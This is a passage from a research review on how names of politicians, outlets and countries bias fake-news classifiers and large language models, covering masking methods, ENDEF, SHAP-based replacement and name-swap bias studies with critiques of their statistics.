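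However, the office is also a political cue. In the fact-checked claims from 2007–2015, 78 per cent of the occurrences of "says president" were in fake claims, and in the Covid posts "president trump" occurred only in fake posts. A classifier can learn from the older claims to associate the president's office with fake news, and this will improve its score on the Covid posts. Because this shortcut does not depend on who is president, the classifier may label accurate stories about any president as fake.

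Wikidata can also supply the wrong office. In one Covid post, Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014, became "Chief Minister of Gujarat", a post he had left six years earlier. In the articles on the 2016 election, the second most common label was "Attorney General of Arkansas". Bill Clinton held that office in the 1970s, so the label almost certainly stands for him. The name "Bill Clinton" marked fake news in that dataset, and a classifier can learn the same association with the label, so replacing the name does not remove the signal.

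### Accuracy with and without names

Murayama and colleagues trained BERT on each of their four datasets and tested it on all of them. These are its accuracies after training on the fact-checked claims. For the last row, they trained it on claims from 2012–2015 and tested it on later ones.

| Test data | Test items | No masking | Deletion | Generic tags | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from the same dataset | about 1,570 | 68.1% | 65.6% | 65.9% | 67.5% |
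| Covid posts, 2020 | about 2,140 | 53.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Election articles, 2016 | about 50 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Celebrity stories | 100 | 66.0% | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Later claims, 2016–2018 | 2,389 | 63.9% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 66.4% |

On claims from the same dataset, replacing names with office labels lowered the score by 0.6 points, or about nine claims. Evidently, either the names were of little use there or other words could provide the same signal.

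The largest gain was on the Covid posts. Without masking, the classifier was barely more accurate than labelling every post real, which would be right 52 per cent of the time. Office labels raised its accuracy by 16 points, or about 340 posts. Deletion alone raised it by 13 points, so most of the improvement came from removing the names. The comparison is inexact because deletion also removes places and organisations, while the plain office method leaves them in.

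Replacing names with labels lowered accuracy on the celebrity stories by seven points, or only seven stories. Murayama and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar labels, since many of the offices and occupations in the celebrity stories never occur in the political datasets and would be new to BERT in the test. But this explanation is incomplete, because deleting names introduces no labels and lowered accuracy just as much. The drop may be due to chance.

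The election test set is smaller still. With office labels, a classifier trained on celebrity stories improved from about 23 correct election articles to 28. The paper marks this gain as statistically significant, but that can't be right with so few articles. Even if the labels introduced no new errors, an exact version of the test the researchers used would give a *p*-value of 0.06, above their threshold of 0.05.

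Another result suggests that the accuracies are unstable. When the researchers trained on celebrity stories and tested on Covid posts, accuracy was 58 per cent without masking, 76 per cent with deletion and 57 per cent with generic tags. Deletion and tagging remove the same names, so removing the names can't explain the 19-point gap between them. Either the tags acted as a misleading cue, or the scores vary widely between training runs. The paper gives only one accuracy for each setting, so readers can't tell which.

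The test on later claims is the best evidence about outdated names, because the politicians change while the type of text stays the same. Office labels raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and also deleting all other names brought the gain to 3.2 points, or about 76 claims. Outdated names therefore seem to lower this classifier's accuracy by a few points. The much larger gain on the Covid posts probably also reflects the change from short political claims to social media posts.

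Sage and Greco ran a similar test on a different task, which was to classify US presidents' answers to interview questions as clear, ambivalent or a refusal to answer. The creators of the dataset had noticed that classifiers did better on answers without named entities, and they suspected that names call for background knowledge that the text doesn't supply. Sage and Greco therefore masked people's names and trained RoBERTa three times under each condition:

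| Names of people | Macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.585 | 0.013 |
| One tag for everyone | 0.570 | 0.006 |
| Numbered tags | 0.566 | 0.016 |

Masking didn't help, and numbered tags were no better than one tag for everyone. The differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Sage and Greco didn't test interviews from other sources or with other speakers, where they say masking might still help. Their result agrees with the small losses that Murayama and colleagues found when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

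### A second model for the names

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues proposed a method called ENDEF (entity debiasing framework), which leaves the names in the text. It trains two models together and later discards one of them:

1. Software extracts the names from a news item. The entity model receives only this list and outputs a number *r*_E, which is positive if the names point towards fake and negative if they point towards real.
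2. The detector, which can be any fake-news classifier, receives the whole text, including the names. It outputs a similar number, *r*_P.
3. During training, the method combines the two into one probability of fake, σ(α·*r*_P + (1 − α)·*r*_E), where σ converts the total into a probability as in logistic regression. The constant α sets the detector's share, and 0.8 worked best.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error of the combined probability plus 0.2 times the error of the entity model on its own.
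5. To classify a new item, the method drops the entity model and uses σ(*r*_P).

The entity model is meant to account for whatever the names alone can predict, so that the detector learns less of it. For example, nearly all the Weibo items from 2010–2017 that mentioned Trump were real. Suppose the entity model has learned this and gives such an item *r*_E = −3, while the detector favours neither label and gives *r*_P = 0 (both values are invented).

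If the detector were trained alone, it would give the item a 0.5 probability of being fake. The item is real, so the error is 0.5, and training would adjust the detector in proportion. With ENDEF, the total is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6, which gives a probability of 0.35. The adjustment to the detector is then proportional to 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, so training pushes it towards "Trump means real" only a little more than half as hard.

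Suppose a fake item about Trump appears in 2018, and the detector gives its wording a score of *r*_P = 0.5, which favours "fake". The entity model still gives −3. Combining the two gives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, a probability of 0.45, so the verdict is "real". Without the entity model, the probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the verdict is "fake".

ENDEF reduces the detector's dependence on names but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. The detector still receives every name, and training still encourages it to use them, though less strongly. Dropping the entity model removes what that model learned about names, but the detector keeps whatever it learned about them.

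Zhu and colleagues tested ENDEF with five detectors on two collections, training on items up to 2017 and testing on items from 2018. They also ran it on ten months of data from a working Chinese detection system. BiGRU is an older type of neural network, EANN is also trained to ignore particular events, MDFEND combines several specialised networks, and BERT-Emo adds measures of emotion to BERT. The first two columns of results show macro-F1 without and with ENDEF, averaged over ten runs.

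| Detector | Weibo | GossipCop | Relative gain in macro-F1, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU | 0.717 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.784 | 2.56% |
| EANN | 0.716 → 0.737 | 0.793 → 0.794 | 0.57% |
| BERT | 0.760 → 0.771 | 0.787 → 0.797 | 0.60% |
| MDFEND | 0.705 → 0.731 | 0.791 → 0.797 | 2.57% |
| BERT-Emo | 0.759 → 0.773 | 0.791 → 0.801 | 0.68% |

Macro-F1 rose in every case, but the gains were small. BERT's macro-F1 on Weibo rose from 0.7601 to 0.7714, and its accuracy from 84.7 to 85.5 per cent, which is about 28 more correct classifications out of 3,711.

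Zhu and colleagues report the live gains as percentages of scores that they could not publish for business reasons. If BERT's macro-F1 on the live data was 0.70, a relative gain of 0.6 per cent would raise it to about 0.704. EANN's accuracy on the same data fell by 0.77 per cent.

These gains seem modest given the reversals in the Weibo data, where Trump's and Messi's names went from appearing mostly in real items to appearing mostly in fake ones. This may be because the two names occur in at most 239 of the roughly 6,100 items from 2018, or 4 per cent, if the counts and the experiments use the same items. Even correcting every error caused by the most misleading names would then change few classifications. BERT may also have relied little on the names, or continued to use them despite ENDEF.

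Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on GossipCop to its longer articles, which average 606 words or word pieces against 120 on Weibo and so contain more cues besides names. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the detectors received only the first 170 words or word pieces of each item, which leaves out most of a typical GossipCop article.

The method also randomly deletes and masks words and names during training, a common way to stop models from memorising details. The paper doesn't report results for this step alone, or whether the detectors without ENDEF also used it. If they didn't, some of the gain may come from this step rather than from the entity model.

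### ENDEF's successors

ENDEF is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025), which tries to detect fake news from the publisher's intentions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FactGuard*, list its scores alongside those of newer methods:

| Method | Macro-F1, Weibo21 | Macro-F1, GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with ENDEF | 0.765 | 0.768 |
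| FactGuard, news text only | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| FactGuard, complete | 0.801 | 0.805 |

He et al. took the first two rows from an earlier paper. ENDEF beats BERT by 1.2 points on Weibo21 (a newer Weibo collection) and by 0.3 on GossipCop. The text-only version of FactGuard does nothing to counter names, yet it matches ENDEF on Weibo21, so building the text classifier differently can produce a gain as large as ENDEF's there.

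The complete FactGuard adds a summary of the event and an assessment of whether the story agrees with common sense, both written by a language model. It aims to reduce the effect of writing style and has no step that removes names. It still scored three to four points higher than its text-only version, which suggests that adding new information about a story helps more than removing names.

Other successors extend ENDEF's idea beyond changes over time. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection based on Dual-Granularity Adversarial Training*, published in 2025, builds on the observation that the link between a name and a label also varies between subject areas, or domains. It represents an article and its named entities separately and trains both representations so that the domain is hard to predict from them. Baly and colleagues similarly trained BERT to make the outlet hard to predict. If a name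 occurs almost only in political news, a representation that reveals the name also reveals the domain, so the training should weaken the name's signal.

*Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) gives less weight to training items that seem to carry biases specific to one domain, and leaves their text unchanged. The weights apply only during training. The developer has to estimate in advance what proportion of items to treat as biased, which the paper lists as a limitation.

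### Finding the influential names with SHAP

Masking every name removes harmless and useful names along with misleading ones. An alternative is to first find out which words a trained classifier relies on. González Silot, Montoro-Montarroso and colleagues (2025) used SHAP for this in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*. SHAP calculates how much each word contributes to the classifier's output by adding the word to different combinations of the other words and averaging the resulting changes.

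Suppose a text has only two words that matter, "Rwanda" and "video", and a classifier gives these invented probabilities of fake:

| Words present | Probability of fake |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| "Rwanda" only | 0.70 |
| "video" only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.76 |

"Rwanda" adds 0.40 if it is added first and 0.36 if "video" is already there, so its contribution is the average, 0.38. "Video" adds 0.10 or 0.06, so its contribution is 0.08. Together they make 0.46, the difference between the text with both words and the text with neither. A real article has too many combinations of words to try them all, so the software estimates the averages. SHAP's estimates, like LIME's, describe how a word affects one particular classifier's output.

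González Silot and colleagues used SHAP to identify the cues their classifiers relied on, one of which was "Rwanda". A country's name is no reason to believe or doubt a story, so they replaced named entities with tags and retrained the classifiers. They report an average improvement of 65.78 per cent on outside data.

That figure is the average of six relative changes in F1, not a gain of 66 points. The same gain in points is a larger relative change when the starting score is low. If one score doubles from 20 to 40 and another rises from 60 to 66, the average relative gain is 55 per cent, although the average score rises by only a third, from 40 to 53. In the study, the average F1 rose from about 37 to about 57 out of 100, a gain of roughly 20 points, or 53 per cent of the starting average. One of the paper's relative changes is also wrong, since a rise from 30.95 to 41.89 is about 35 per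 cent, not 1.29.

A gain of 20 points is still much larger than ENDEF's. But the researchers also removed web addresses, hashtags, emoticons and user mentions. Each of these can identify a source or a campaign, and hashtags often contain names, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from removing the names themselves.

### Choosing words by matching articles

*Propensity score matching* comes from medical and social research, where scientists often can't assign people to treatments at random. They instead compare treated people with untreated ones who were about equally likely to receive the treatment. *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* applies this to words. The "treatment" is the presence of a word in an article, and the method has four steps for each word:

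1. Estimate from the rest of each article how likely it is to contain the word. This probability is the propensity score.
2. Pair each article that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar score.
3. Compare the labels within the pairs, using a chi-square statistic.
4. Rank all words by this statistic and train the classifier on the highest-ranked ones.

For "trump", most pairs would consist of two articles about American politics, only one of which names him. If 52 of the articles naming Trump and 50 of their partners were fake in 100 such pairs, his name would add almost no information about the label beyond what the subject provides, even if it is a strong marker in the dataset as a whole. The word "nightmare" would rank much higher if its figures were 65 and 45.

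The paper tested this on the two parts of FakeNewsNet, training a logistic regression on the political news and testing it on the celebrity news, and the reverse. The baseline was a classifier that used the words found in the most articles. These were the top five words from the political part under each method:

| Most frequent words | Words chosen by matching |
|---|---|
| trump, obama, senator, donald, action | makes, leaves, confirmed, nightmare, inside |

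Matching raised AUC from 0.56 to 0.68 in one direction and from 0.63 to 0.67 in the other. But the baseline is weak because it ignores the labels. Politicians' names top the list because political articles mention politicians. A fairer comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would rank words by how well they predict the label, with and without matching.

The test also favoured the method because politicians' names are rare in celebrity news, so a classifier loses nothing there by ignoring them. The words that replaced them look like clickbait, which might distinguish tabloid sites from other publishers without distinguishing false stories from true ones. Matching also accounts only for differences that appear in the articles' words. If all the fake articles came from a few websites, matching could still select phrases typical of those websites.

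### When masking can help

The results suggest that masking improves accuracy when a classifier relies on names, the names' associations with the labels change between training and use, and the remaining words are still informative. In the test on later political claims, which meets these conditions, masking gained two to three points. When the associations stay the same, as they do when the test articles come from the same dataset as the training articles, masking can only remove information. Murayama and colleagues mostly found small losses in this case, as did Sage and Greco.

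Masking names can't help much when the rest of the text gives the same information, as in ISOT, where writing style identifies Reuters articles. Wan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite news items in a formal or informal tone, pairing tone with label in the training data and reversing the pairing in the test data. DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80 to 7 per cent, and three detectors designed to resist bias fell from 77–78 per cent to between 9 and 15 per cent. Masking names would not prevent this failure, because the tone would remain.

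Wan and colleagues propose having a language model paraphrase or summarise every item before training and before classification. In the tone test, summaries raised DeBERTa's accuracy to 49 per cent and paraphrases raised it to 53 per cent, a large recovery but still far below the original 80 per cent. Rewriting complements masking, because a summary of a story about Trump will normally still name him.

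The name-recognition software also misses some cues about people. One of the strongest markers of fake news in the Covid posts was "donaldtrump", written as one word after a web link, and software trained on ordinary prose may not recognise it as a name. Nicknames, slogans and phrases such as "the former first lady" can identify a person without naming them.

If the label records whether a story is true, masking names can remove the detail that makes it true or false. In FA-KES, a collection about the Syrian war, a report that puts an attack in the wrong town can become identical to a correct one once every town's name is replaced with LOC. Similarly, a false report about a particular politician can become "PER met governors in LOC on Tuesday", which is probably true of somebody in most weeks.

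Systems that check claims against evidence need the names. *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the entities in a news item to guide a search for outside information, which several language models then discuss. In *LiveFact*, the same invented names appear in the claim and the evidence, so the claim can still be checked.

Masking has a mixed effect on political bias. With generic tags, a classifier passes every name-swap test because articles that differ only in the politician's name become identical. Office labels don't guarantee this, because Trump and Obama would get the same label but a senator who had never been president would get a different one.

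Even an accurate classifier can wrongly flag credible outlets on one political side more often than on the other. Neither Murayama and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues compared false-positive rates by political side, so their gains in accuracy don't show whether removing names makes a classifier fairer.

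## Names in the judgements of large language models

People can ask a chatbot in ordinary words whether a news story is true, even though nobody trained the large language model behind it on a fake-news dataset. During pretraining, the model learns to predict words from an enormous body of text. Its developer then tunes it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automated graders prefer.

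Those answers can influence people. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes two experiments in which 705 politically diverse Americans interacted with chatbots that checked headlines. Participants changed their judgements after a fact-check even when it was wrong or inconclusive.

A model can associate a politician's name with dishonesty because many web pages do. Researchers can't calculate an LMI score for this association because the pretraining text isn't labelled "real" or "fake", and many developers don't release it. Tuning can add other associations. Reward models score a model's answers during tuning, and some favoured left-leaning content even when trained on statements known to be true, according to earlier research cited by Germani and Spitale (2025) in *Source framing triggers systematic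 evaluation bias in Large Language Models*.

Pretraining also gives a language model facts about politicians, such as which offices Trump held and when, whereas a logistic regression trained on ISOT has only a weight for the word "trump". Changing a name can therefore change the language model's answer for good reasons as well as bad ones. Researchers have no labelled corpus to inspect, so they mostly run name-swap tests, which they have used on several kinds of judgement.

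### Sentiment towards 1,319 politicians

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, took 450 sentences from European news, split equally between positive, neutral and negative sentiment towards the person mentioned. They inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence and asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 to classify the sentiment towards that politician. Repeating this in six languages gave nearly 25 million answers.

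The right answer should not depend on the name. In the paper's example, someone "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", which is favourable whoever the person is. The researchers rejected sentences that fit only one person, such as a report on Angela Merkel's coalition talks with Germany's Social Democrats. A few doubtful sentences got through, including one about somebody recommending closer ties between Mussolini and Hitler, which makes little sense with a present-day politician in Mussolini's place.

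To measure how much a model's answers vary with the name, the researchers use entropy. If *p*₊, *p*₀ and *p*₋ are the shares of names for which the model answers positive, neutral and negative, the entropy for one sentence is

*H* = −(*p*₊ log *p*₊ + *p*₀ log *p*₀ + *p*₋ log *p*₋)

where a share of zero adds nothing. The model's inconsistency in a language is the average of *H* over all the sentences. Here are invented answers for ten names in three sentences, with logarithms to base 2:

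| Sentence | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1.16 |

The inconsistency is the average, 0.54. Its maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58, which a model would reach if its answers always split equally three ways.

Entropy doesn't show which politicians benefit. Sentence C scores 1.16 whether the one negative answer is for a communist or a nationalist. Entropy also doesn't show whether the answers are right, since a model that always answered "neutral" would have an inconsistency of zero. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore also report accuracy.

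Inconsistency was above zero for all 42 combinations of model and language. The researchers averaged the sentiment by political alignment and found it more positive for left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians and more negative for right-wing and far-right ones. Donald Trump averaged −0.23 and Marine Le Pen −0.28, compared with +0.13 for John F. Kennedy, apparently on a scale from −1 for a negative answer to +1 for a positive one. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

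The bias was also stronger in larger models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen favoured the left over the far right more strongly than their smaller versions did. The larger Qwen's answers were also more alike across languages. Larger models were more accurate at the task overall, so the stronger bias doesn't come from a general inability to process the sentences. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the implicit patterns in their training text.

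The pattern has exceptions. In one set of significance tests for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, far-right politicians did better than ordinary right-wing ones. The paper gives the same results, to four decimal places, for both English and Chinese, so one of the two sets is evidently a copying mistake.

As a remedy, the researchers tried replacing each politician's name with one that GPT-4 invented to suit the same gender, birth year and country. This reduced inconsistency, slightly raised accuracy in most cases, and largely removed the political differences. The averages for individual invented names ranged only from −0.06 to +0.04. This supports the view that the models were responding to the politicians and not just to how the names sound.

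Replacing names with invented ones is only a partial remedy. Invented women's names got slightly more positive answers than men's, and three of the ten lowest-scoring names belonged to men called Vladimir. Like masking, the replacement also removes information about who the person is, though it leaves a natural sentence.

All of this concerns sentiment. A model might rate a sentence about Le Pen as more hostile than the same sentence about Kennedy and still give the same answer for both on whether the event happened.

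### The same motion from different parties

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a party's name changes a model's support for a proposal. Models voted for or against real parliamentary motions, first with no party named and then with the motion attributed to each party in turn.

Their Entity Bias Index (EBI) compares the two. If *R*(*x*, *i*) is 1 when the model supports motion *i* from party *x* and 0 when it opposes it, and *R*(–, *i*) is its vote with no party named, then for *n* motions

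EBI(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ[*R*(*x*, *i*) − *R*(–, *i*)] × 100%

Suppose a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named. Naming a party turns 80 votes from "for" to "against" and 30 from "against" to "for". The model now supports 550 motions, so the index is −5 per cent. A model that switched 50 votes to "against" and none to "for" would also get −5 per cent, although it changed fewer than half as many votes.

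The published heatmaps seem to avoid this cancellation. They show one Spanish-language model with both a positive and a negative bias towards the same parties, which the formula can't produce. The heatmaps probably count the two kinds of switch separately.

| Parliament | Motions | Parties | Parties that most consistently lost support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | VVD, SGP, PVV, FvD |
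| Norway, 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | H, FrP |
| Spain, 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | PP, Vox |

All the parties in the last column are conservative or further right. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o-mini, which lowered its support for right-wing parties' motions in all three countries. The index already accounts for a model's own leanings. Even with no party named, the models voted most like left-wing parties, and naming the parties moved their votes further left.

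Gains in support were smaller and less clearly political. Llama 2 became more supportive of motions from Spanish parties of every kind. Mistral-7B became less supportive of nearly all Norwegian parties, and a small DeepSeek model became less supportive of nearly all Spanish ones. In these cases, the presence of a party's name seems to have mattered more than which party it was.

Some of this is probably because the models' votes are unstable. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the voting instruction without changing its meaning, the smaller models sometimes switched votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The results for those two are therefore more convincing, although both models are now old.

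A party's name can also help a model interpret a motion. The researchers gave the models only the part of each motion that asks for action, because the introduction and reasons might sway them. Without those, the purpose of some motions is unclear, and a model could reasonably infer it from the party. In any case, a vote expresses a preference, so a changed vote isn't a factual error.

### Who is speaking

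In political news, a name often identifies the speaker rather than the subject. Germani and Spitale had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, each under ten descriptions of the author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The descriptions included no author, "a person from China" and another language model.

When no author was named, the models agreed closely with each other. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered all four models' agreement with them. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. In the most extreme example, its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero when the author was changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

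Germani and Spitale call this anti-Chinese bias. But on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek gave slightly higher agreement ratings to statements attributed to Chinese people and slightly lower ones to those attributed to Americans. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, proposes a narrower explanation for the Taiwan example: the model lowers its rating when a statement doesn't fit the position it associates with the speaker.

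Loi tested this idea in a preregistered study in which models rated the strength of short policy arguments. Two of the arguments concerned American AI policy, one based on national security and the other on civil rights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave these average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the arguments came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, or from College Republicans:

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
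|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

With GPT-6 Sol, Republicans gained 0.28 on national security and lost 0.02 on civil rights, a difference of 0.30. A simple preference for Republicans would have given them the same advantage in both rows. An index that averages over all texts, as the EBI does, would hide much of this difference.

In German and Swiss examples, the effects for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also depended on the argument. GPT-4o's effects were below 0.05 for every pair of sources it rated. Misfit doesn't explain everything, because Sonnet 4.5 also treated two German groups differently when both came from the same side of the debate. The study had no condition without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's national-security argument lost points or the Republicans' argument gained them.

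### The outlet's name

A publisher's name can have an even stronger effect. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to classify YouTube videos and news articles as liberal, neutral or conservative. The article labels came from AllSides and from Ad Fontes, another organisation that rates news for political slant. These are GPT-4o's accuracies when it had no worked examples to follow:

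| Information given | YouTube videos | Ad Fontes articles | AllSides articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 64% | 69% | 50% |
| Outlet | 63% | 80% | 88% |
| Title and outlet | 64% | 78% | 74% |

On the AllSides articles, GPT-4o did best when given no part of the article. Most of those articles have the same label as their outlet, so the outlet's reputation was enough to classify them, and adding the title made the results worse.

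The outlet's name also changed labels for items with no political content. GPT-4o classified a video titled "The yule log Christmas tradition" as neutral, but as conservative when given Fox News as the source. The label for a *Daily Mail* video about snow in Britain changed in the same way. These changes went against the instructions, which told the model to classify titles without ideological content as neutral.

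Haroon and colleagues found that naming the channel made the classification of liberal and conservative news videos more accurate, even for non-political ones. But their YouTube labels come from the politics of the Twitter users who share a video, not from its content. By that standard, 201 of the 408 non-political news videos are liberal or conservative. A Christmas video shared mostly by conservatives can be labelled "conservative", and a model that predicts this label from "Fox News" correctly identifies the audience's politics without detecting any slant in the video.

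The researchers also looked at items whose label differed from their outlet's politics. For 21 videos from conservative channels that were not labelled conservative, GPT-4o was 45 per cent accurate with the title alone. When it also had the channel's name, it got every one wrong. For 40 videos from liberal channels that were not labelled liberal, accuracy was 66 per cent with the name and 63 per cent without it. One possible reason is that the list of liberal outlets includes the Associated Press and ABC News, which GPT-4o may treat as neutral. Both groups are small, but the first result shows that an outlet's name can completely override a title.

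### Countries in invented conflicts

Readers of war reports may blame or excuse the countries named in them. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues wrote 61 scenarios of possible international crimes, set in the future. In one, Russia's armed forces bomb an apartment building in a place called Eastville to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. A second version swaps Russia and Ukraine and changes nothing else.

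Seven models with publicly available weights responded to 5,600 such pairs. Depending on the task, they had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the victim. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored how much the two responses in each pair differed in loaded language, seriousness, depth of argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility. It rated each difference from 0 to 3, so the total ranges from 0 (equal treatment) to 15.

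Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers included controls. Half of the 32 country pairs were in conflict or tension. The other half, the controls, were pairs of either invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, or peaceful neighbours, such as France and Germany.

| Model | Conflict or tension | Controls | Difference | Pairs with one version rejected as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
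| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

(The last column covers only the pairs in conflict or tension.)

Every model treated countries in conflict less evenly than the controls, but much of each score is ordinary variation. When Abboud and colleagues kept the countries the same and only added "Please" to the first line of the prompt, the responses for countries in conflict differed by 2.54 points on average. Swapping the countries in the same scenarios produced a difference of 3.78 points, so the swap itself added 1.24 points, about a third of what a name-swap test without this baseline would have reported.

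In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more even-handed, the opposite of what Elbouanani and colleagues found for sentiment. Part of the reason is that GPT-OSS-120B declined about a fifth of the prompts on countries in conflict, usually in both versions, which counts as equal treatment.

For some pairs, the responses that favoured one side mostly favoured the same one: Ukraine over Russia in 86 per cent of cases, Israel over Iran in 89 per cent and the United States over China in 76 per cent. "Favoured" means only that the country came out better than the other did in the same role. For China and Taiwan, and for Israel and Palestine, the favoured side switched when the judge was asked in a second way.

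Some of the lean towards certain countries may come from Claude, the model used as the judge. When the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude in a smaller sample, the share of cases favouring the United States over China fell from 79 to 54 per cent, and the share favouring Israel over Iran fell from 87 to 64 per cent. The share favouring Ukraine over Russia fell less, from 82 to 72 per cent. The total scores hardly changed, so the finding that countries are treated unequally is more reliable than the finding about which countries benefit.

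The last column of the table suggests a different cause. The two Qwen models often analysed one version of a scenario but rejected the other as factually wrong. Without the pairs with such a rejection, Qwen3.5-122B's score for countries in conflict drops from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling it to assume the stated facts were accurate lowered the score by about one point. Moving the scenarios from 2028 to 2023, a year the models' training text covers, raised the larger Qwen model's score by 1.2 points. Abboud and colleagues conclude that a model may compare a scenario with what it has learned about the two countries and object only to the version that seems implausible.

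Developers also run their own tests. Abboud and colleagues cite one that OpenAI published in October 2025 and one that Anthropic published the following month. Both use a language model as a grader, and Anthropic's compares responses to paired prompts. Abboud and colleagues argue that such tests often miss differences in wording, argument and legal reasoning. Tests of how a model handles opposing political views also measure something different from what a name swap measures. If one prompt asks for the case for a tax cut and the other for the case against it, the position changes along with any names.

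### When a different name should change the answer

A claim can be true of one person and false of another, and a language model can often check this using its pretraining or a web search, unlike a classifier that sees only the text. If a model's verdict changes when the name in a claim is swapped, the change is therefore not evidence of bias until someone has checked whether each version is true.

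The case is different when the name belongs to the speaker. Fact-checking systems may receive this name even when it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Whether unemployment fell last year, for example, doesn't depend on which senator said so. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes the "statement originator" in its prompt, along with summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles. The name is sometimes necessary, since nobody can check "I never voted for a tax increase" without knowing who said it.

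Loi defends a broader use of the speaker's identity, since ignoring all sources would discard useful evidence. When nobody can verify a claim directly, who makes it is evidence, particularly if the speaker has something to lose. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax gives a reader more reason to take the argument seriously than an environmental group does.

Loi objects to how models use a source's identity. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, the model's rating of an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. The model's stated reason was that his change of mind made the argument more credible. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for keeping the limit fell from 0.65 to 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation close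 to the Social Democrats, because the position seemed out of character. The model was therefore inconsistent in how it treated surprising sources, and in the second case doubts about whether the foundation would say such a thing lowered the rating of the argument itself.

When a model judges whether a claim is true, the speaker's record should matter less as the evidence improves. Suppose 50 per cent of Senator A's claims on some subject are true and 30 per cent of Senator B's. With no other evidence, a model could reasonably doubt B more. Now suppose it receives a statistical report that is 20 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability that the claim is true rises to 95 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 5, so a model that still gave the two senators opposite verdicts would be relying on the name far more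 than the evidence justifies.

The experiments on sentiment, votes, arguments and legal analysis don't measure whether a model is harder on Trump than on Biden when it judges whether news is true. *LiveFact* comes closer because it tests verdicts on truth, but it replaces real names with invented ones instead of comparing one politician with another.

*Veracity Bias and Beyond* (2025) presents the same solution to a problem as the work of people from different demographic groups and checks whether the model's verdict on its correctness changes. Who wrote a solution doesn't affect whether it is correct, so any systematic change is a bias. The same design could test political names by attributing one checkable claim, such as a figure for last year's unemployment, to politicians of different parties and supplying the same evidence each time. Repeating each prompt with a trivial change of wording,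 as Abboud and colleagues did, would show how many verdicts change even when the name stays the same.
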